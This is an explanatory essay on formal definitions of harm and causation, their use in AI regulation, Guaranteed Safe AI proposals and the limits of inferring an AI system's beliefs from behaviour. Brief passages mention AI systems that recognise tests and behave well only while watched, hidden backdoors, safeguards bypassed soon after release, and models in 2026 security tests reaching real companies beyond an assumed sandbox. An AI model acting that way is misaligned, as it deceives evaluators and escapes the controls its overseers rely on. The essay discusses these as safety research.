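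In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley drew a more radical conclusion from such failures. He thought the comparative account was beyond repair, and no rival had won acceptance. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues reply that their definition solves the two problems Bradley considered most serious, preemption and the difference between harming and failing to benefit.

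Bradley could answer that the definition does roughly what he recommended, since it replaces harm with cause, utility and a default, and that the old disputes are now about which default to choose. Beckers and colleagues admit that they have no general method for choosing one. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain will choose different defaults. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital choose different defaults. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would probably have found, while the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Anyone who has to apply the AI Act cannot drop the word "harm", as Bradley wanted to.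 The definition doesn't settle which default is right, but to apply it both sides must state what a patient is entitled to expect, and a regulator could set that standard in advance.

### Default actions or default utilities

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, repair the comparative account differently, by comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. They define harm as the expected loss of utility relative to that default, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better. Jonathan Richens was then at DeepMind, and a talk he gave led Beckers and colleagues to work on harm.

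The best argument for this approach is how much Richens and colleagues did with it. Under mild assumptions about what users care about, they proved a result about machines whose objectives depend only on actions and outcomes, not on what would have happened otherwise. Any such machine will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment, even if its makers retrain it. They also applied their measure to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. They argue that Beckers and colleagues' definition could not handle this model, because dose and symptoms vary continuously and the definition requires a search through every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues concede that the search is hard in general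 but expect most policy questions to need only a few variables.

The accounts give different answers when a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness.

| Case | Comparative account | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps his golf clubs | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| No tip, where waiters expect one | Harm | Harm | Harm |
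| No tip, where nobody expects one | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Standard drug, rare allergic reaction | Harm | No harm if the default is prescribing the drug, harm if it is no treatment | Harm |

Beckers and colleagues think the natural default action here is to follow clinical guidelines. The doctor followed them, so comparing the doctor's action with that default would show no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use a state of health as the default, and the patient has clearly fallen below it. Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is a baseline, not a recommendation. Anyone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is implicitly comparing it with no treatment, and by that comparison it did. This answer supports the verdict of harm but leaves open who chooses the baseline. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection, though they have no rule for choosing a default utility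 either.

Richens and colleagues also offer a counterexample. Batman again keeps his golf clubs, but he doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob Robin and would not dare to if Robin were holding a club. Eve robs Robin. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Batman harmed Robin, whereas Richens and colleagues think he merely failed to help. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman caused harm but deny that saying so blames him, since forest fires harm people too. Their position is consistent, but it limits how a regulator can use the definition. A law against causing harm in this sense would apply to Batman, so it would also need a test of blameworthiness, which would clear him because he did not know about Eve's plan.

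Another counterexample is harder to answer. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer does not, so the soldier would have died either way. But if one holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer harmed him under the definition proposed by Beckers and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues set a similar case aside as an unsolved problem about causation in general.

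The two approaches also lead to different figures. Suppose that a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, yet doctors prefer treatment 1. If the effects are independent, the calculations are:

- With no treatment as the default action, treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 harms the patients it kills who would otherwise have recovered, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent.
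- With a cure as the default utility, treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, or 20 per cent. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but whom treatment 2 would have cured. Since 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent die after treatment 1, this comes to 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent.

Both methods explain the doctors' preference. Beckers and colleagues object that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so treating nobody would be better than treatment 2. This follows only if harm is weighted heavily. Richens and colleagues maximise expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment is better only if λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 for aripiprazole, so the objection applies to the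 cautious settings they consider suitable for medicine.

### Harm as a preset category

All these definitions assume that someone already knows which outcomes matter. The legal scholars Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, think this assumption is premature. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, for whom a problem begins as a feeling that something is wrong and only later becomes a concept. If regulators start with a fixed category such as harm, they may overlook whatever does not fit it. Self-driving cars may be statistically safer than human drivers and still leave people uneasy about giving up control. Workers replaced by machines may lose a sense of purpose and community as well as their wages. Cocito and colleagues add that European law ties harm closely to violations of fundamental rights, which presuppose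 an identifiable violator and victim, and that there may be neither when AI systems are large and opaque.

A defender of the formal definition can reply that utility may include anything a person cares about, including unease and loss of purpose. This answers the objection that harm is too narrow a concept, but not the one about timing. Someone has to notice the unease before it can enter the model, and the definition doesn't help with that. Its users would need to consult the people affected before listing the outcomes.

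### Adding up harm

A regulator often has to choose between policies that each harm somebody, and so needs to measure how much harm each one does. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm relative to an alternative as max(0, min(d, v(o′)) − v(o)), and takes the largest value over all the alternatives for which H2's causal condition holds. The harm is how far the value of the actual outcome, v(o), falls below the default, d, or below the value of the best outcome the agent could have caused, if that is lower.

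Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. A customer who has only $5 and leaves $1 does 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 units of harm. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would be happiest with all $30. Unlike a machine that maximises utility, one that minimises harm will therefore accept an outcome that is good enough.

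The obvious way to extend this to a population is to multiply each harm by its probability and add up the results, but Beckers and colleagues show that the total can mislead because it ignores who suffers. If two policies each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the total is 1,000 for both, even if one harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority.

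They propose naming in advance the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately. If the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin β, they add a penalty α to the total harm. Suppose the minority has 10,000 members, β is 0.05, and the population's average harm is 0.01. Under the random policy, the minority's average is about the same as the population's, so the total remains 1,000. Under the other policy, the minority's average is 0.1, which is 0.09 above the population's, so the total rises to 1,000 + α. If α is large enough, the regulator will always choose a policy that keeps every named group within the margin, provided one exists.

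Adding up harms also allows many trivial ones to outweigh a grave one. If a moderate headache is even a millionth as bad as a death, five million headaches are worse than four deaths, which most people would deny. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that intuitions about such cases form a cycle. People think one death is worse than five million headaches, and that exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse still. Yet they see nothing wrong with five million people running that same risk by driving out to buy headache pills. Beckers and colleagues explain the cycle by saying that people ignore a small risk when it is familiar, like driving, and exaggerate it when it is unfamiliar, like poison gas. Their proposed measure therefore replaces each probability with a weight that can be higher or lower before adding up the harms.

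This second correction is more doubtful than the penalty for unfairness. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer must decide how fast its driverless cars should go. The chance of a fatal accident is one in a million at the speed limit and half that at 80 per cent of the limit. A quick, safe trip has utility 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. Expected utility is then about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, which favours the slower cars. Most people nevertheless want a car that drives at the limit, and the measure gives the same result if a one-in-a-million risk has zero weight. But with zero weight, the risk adds nothing to the total harm, however many people face it. Over ten million trips, the faster cars would kill about five more people, and the total would include none of those deaths. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably accept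 higher risks from activities they regard as part of normal life, and they leave it to policymakers to decide how far to follow such attitudes. A driver can perhaps accept the risk for himself, but a manufacturer that sells enough cars knows that some people will die.

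## How far the answers depend on the choice of model

Anyone who applies these definitions has to choose a model first, and different models can give different answers. Giving a one-in-a-million risk zero weight is one such choice. The choice of variables matters more, because it determines which alternatives can be compared with what happened. Halpern and his co-authors freely admitted this, and much of the criticism of their work starts from it.

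### A rescue with a broken arm

Beckers and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. Shiffrin thinks the rescue harmed Betty, because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the model includes that option, and then on the default utility.

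| Veronica's options in the model | What Betty is entitled to expect | Did the rescue harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her, or save her with a broken arm | Anything | No |
| The same, or save her unhurt | To come out unhurt | Yes |
| The same, or save her unhurt | Only to drown | No |

Beckers and colleagues find the last row quite defensible, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty. They do not generally expect there to be a unique correct model.

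Some models are still better than others. A lifeguard could testify about whether anyone could have pulled Betty out of that current without injuring her, and a court could use the evidence to decide which options belong in the model. The court could not use evidence to settle the default in the same way.

The size of the model also determines whether anyone can finish the calculation. Judging harm is at least as hard as judging causation. When a cause may consist of several events, judging causation is DP-complete, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete, because one must also show that no smaller set of events would do. There are about a million sets to try with 20 variables that could be held fixed, and more than 10⁹⁰ with 300. The small models that Beckers and colleagues have in mind are enough for the Betty example, but probably not for a machine that must predict the effects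 of its actions on a whole city.

### Same equations, different verdicts

A harder problem remains even when everyone agrees on the variables and the equations. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues concede that actual causation "is not yet a fully solved problem". They imagine two soldiers waiting for an officer to say whether to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier is loyal, and the other is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the suspect dies either way.

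The loyal soldier shoots if the officer gives the order, and the spy shoots if the officer does not. Consider first the case where the officer gives the order. If we hold fixed that the spy did not shoot, the victim would have lived without the order, so the order caused the death, which sounds right. In the other case, the officer gives no order and the spy shoots. If we hold fixed that the loyal soldier did not shoot, the victim would have lived had the officer given the order, so keeping silent caused the death. That sounds much less plausible, even though the calculation has the same form.

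Halpern had worked on this kind of problem for years. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he called it a serious defect in the definition he had published with Pearl, and proposed to repair the definition with information about what normally happens. He developed the idea with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. In their main example, an assassin has poison ready for a victim's coffee but changes his mind at the last minute. A bodyguard, who does not know this, adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives.

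Let A be 1 if the assassin leaves the poison out, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then VS = max(A, B), the same equation as for the forest fire that either match could start alone. If each match is part of the cause of the fire, the antidote must be part of the cause of the victim's survival. Most people would say that the antidote did nothing, since there was no poison in the coffee.

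Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal. They write s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′, and they allow some pairs to be incomparable. AC2 then also requires the alternative situation, in which the outcome does not happen, to be at least as normal as what actually happened.

| | What happened | Alternative that AC2 needs | Which is more normal? |
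|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Both men drop matches and the forest burns | Neither drops a match and the forest survives | The alternative |
| Coffee | No poison, antidote, victim survives | Poison, no antidote, victim dies | Neither |

People do not usually drop lit matches in dry forests, so the alternative to the fire is more normal and the matches still count. In the coffee example, the alternative leaves out the antidote, which is more normal than adding it, but includes poison, which is less normal than leaving it out. Halpern and Hitchcock do not rank two situations when each is more typical in some respect, unless there is a special reason to do so. The alternative is therefore not at least as normal as what happened, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

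Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately let "normal" mean either usual or in keeping with a rule. Suppose a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers say only the weather caused the deaths, others say the neighbour's failure was also a cause, and others say the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Each view corresponds to a different normality ordering over the same equations. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, watering is more normal than not watering and the failure is a cause, but it need not be if there was no arrangement.

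One objection is that causation is supposed to be a fact about the world, whereas promises and customs are not. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". Once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations, which one could test by intervening. People then judge which event was the cause in order to assign responsibility or decide what to change, and for those purposes it makes sense to consider what people were supposed to do.

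The reply is persuasive about broken promises, but it also lets in prejudices that a court should exclude. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they thought badly of that person. They also recall that less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, treating what was usual as correct. A normality ordering can represent these prejudices as easily as it can represent a traffic law. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that a lawyer who relies on an ordering has to argue for it. An engineer who builds one into a machine should have to argue for it too.

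### Adding detail

A more detailed model might settle the dispute. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock imagined adding variables one at a time. If the verdict eventually stopped changing, that would be a strong reason to accept the model reached by then. If it never stopped, the notion of a cause would be unstable. They did not know the general conditions under which verdicts stop changing.

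In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) examined how adding variables to a model affects verdicts under the 2005 definition. He considered only additions that preserve all the relations between the existing variables, and found that the verdict on a single event can still alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" for ever. But this requires the new variables to take abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about normality, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.

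The bottle example shows the permitted change. In the model with only three variables, the 2005 definition counts both Suzy's and Billy's throws as causes. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle rules out Billy's throw as a cause.

Halpern's result favours the defence in a lawsuit. If the defendant's action counts as a cause, he can look for another variable that would clear him, but the plaintiff cannot turn a non-cause into a cause by adding detail to the model. The theorem gives no rule for when to stop looking, and it helps only if both sides agree about what is normal.

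In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay*, Glymour and colleagues (2010) raised a more basic objection, that philosophers were testing definitions against their intuitions about a handful of small examples. These are a tiny fraction of the possible cases, since an outcome can depend on five yes-or-no variables in 2³² ways, or more than four billion. Glymour and colleagues also saw no reason to treat philosophers' intuitions about such cases as the standard of correctness. They doubted that this method would find a correct account, though they did not deny that one might exist.

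In one of their examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so all five go.

In a model with only the votes and the result, the modified definition makes the third person's vote to stay part of a cause of going, which seems absurd. Changing the second vote alone makes no difference, because the last four people would then all oppose the first, and in that case the first person's choice wins. Changing the second and third votes together produces a majority for staying, so the pair counts as a cause.

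Halpern replied to such examples by adding variables that record how the result came about, in this case which rule decided the vote. One can then hold fixed the fact that the rule about the last four did not apply, so changing the second vote alone leaves the decision to the majority, which wants to stay. The second vote is therefore a cause by itself, and AC3 excludes the third. Halpern argued that in each problem case he examined, the original model fitted two stories that prompt different intuitions, so no definition could have given the right answer for both.

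This explains the bad verdicts but does not fully answer the complaint about method. Halpern still judged the improved models by whether they gave the intuitively correct answer, and a modeller who knows which answer he wants can keep adding variables until he gets it. Halpern also pointed out that other researchers had used causal models outside philosophy, to find the causes of software errors and to predict how people assign responsibility. These uses are better evidence because both can fail in ways that a modeller cannot explain away.

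Beckers and colleagues make a more modest case for explicit models. They argue that a debate about a verdict on harm "cannot even be had" until people state the causal structure they are assuming, but they do not claim that a causal model determines a unique verdict. The ranch example supports this, because someone who still thinks the third vote mattered has to say which rule he thinks decided the result.

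### Guarantees relative to a model

A dispute over a model after an accident is a nuisance, but an engineer who uses a model to prove in advance that a machine is safe depends on it much more heavily. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide such proofs or something close to them. Halpern was one of the 17 authors, though not one of the lead or core authors. The proposal has three parts:

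- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because even tests that find failures cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone may have hidden a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger, or a system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Conditions also change after testing. Other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used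 to them, and a good record from the early years would then be a poor guide. They compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

For some tasks the three parts look manageable. When a program is translated from one language to another, the specification is that both versions do the same thing and that the new one has no security holes of certain kinds. The world model need only describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. The requirement that a household robot never harm anyone is far harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues "an appealing starting point", but say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

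The printed version of the definition is also simpler than the original. It uses only the but-for test, so the drone that bombed the refugees would satisfy a specification against causing harm. A real specification would need the full definition, which takes more computation.

Critics doubt that an adequate world model can exist for open settings. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that a proof is about a model, not the world, and that nobody has models good enough to prove strong claims about most of the physical threats people fear from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples suggest the scale of the problem. In one, a system screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

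Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three answers. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

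The answer about uncertainty is sound, but for a long proof it gives a strong guarantee only if the world model is very unlikely to be wrong at each step. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each one, the system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an ε of one in a thousand guarantees a probability of only about 37 per cent. An ε of one in a million guarantees 99.9 per cent, but somebody has to justify that figure for a model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest covering a range of possible human behaviour, but widening that range reduces what the machine can safely do.

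The argument from dangerous planners is weaker. It implies that a machine could contain a good world model, but this doesn't mean people could read or check it. The point about assumptions is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be false. In the security tests that Anthropic described in 2026, everyone involved assumed that the test machines had no internet access. A valid proof based on that assumption would not have stopped the models from reaching real companies.

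The verifier now looks like the easiest part of the programme. In 2024 formal proofs about software took a great deal of specialised work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. This does little to answer the critics' objection, because checking a proof does not show whether the model matches the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the core authors, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a system that would estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Such an estimate requires less of the world model than a proof does, but it also gives a weaker assurance of safety.

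### Inferring a machine's model from its behaviour

One might avoid defining harmful advice by requiring only that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this option, but point out that it requires a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can learn about an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour. They assume that the system chooses the best action according to its internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where the system learned. The observer sees the actions and their results, but not the model.

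In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. In other cases the observer can rule some actions out, especially if the new conditions were already common in training. But if the system's only information is that something has changed, the observer cannot rule out any action.

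Bellot and colleagues then ask how much harm the system believes it is doing. They measure harm against a baseline action, as Richens and colleagues did, and not against Halpern's default utility. Let p be the probability of a good outcome after the chosen action and p₀ the probability after the baseline. The perceived harm, Ω, is the probability, according to the system's own model, that the baseline would have turned out well and the chosen action turns out badly. Behaviour limits it to this range:

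max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ Ω ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p)

The posted version of the theorem has p in place of 1 − p, which does not fit the paper's own definition of harm.

In the earlier example, the treatment saves 80 per cent of patients and half would recover without it, so p is 0.8, p₀ is 0.5, and Ω can be anything from 0 to 0.2. A system that prescribes the treatment may believe that every patient who dies after treatment would have died anyway, or that all of them would have recovered without it. Its prescriptions would be the same in both cases. The earlier figure of 10 per cent depended on the assumption that the treatment's effects were independent of who would have recovered without it, and the system need not believe that.

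Bellot and colleagues overstate this in their introduction, where they write that an observer provably cannot infer perceived harm from behaviour alone. The theorem allows a rough inference, within a range that narrows as outcomes become more certain. If a treatment saves 99 per cent of patients, perceived harm is at most 1 per cent. Intended fairness is much harder to infer. They measure fairness by whether a person would have done equally well as a member of another group, and on that measure any behaviour is compatible with a system that intends to be fair.

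These limits apply to an observer who can see only the system's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues see them as support for designing or inferring world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues had urged. A hospital that could inspect the system's model could check whether it predicts that the treatment will kill patients who would otherwise have recovered, and ask its doctors whether that is true.
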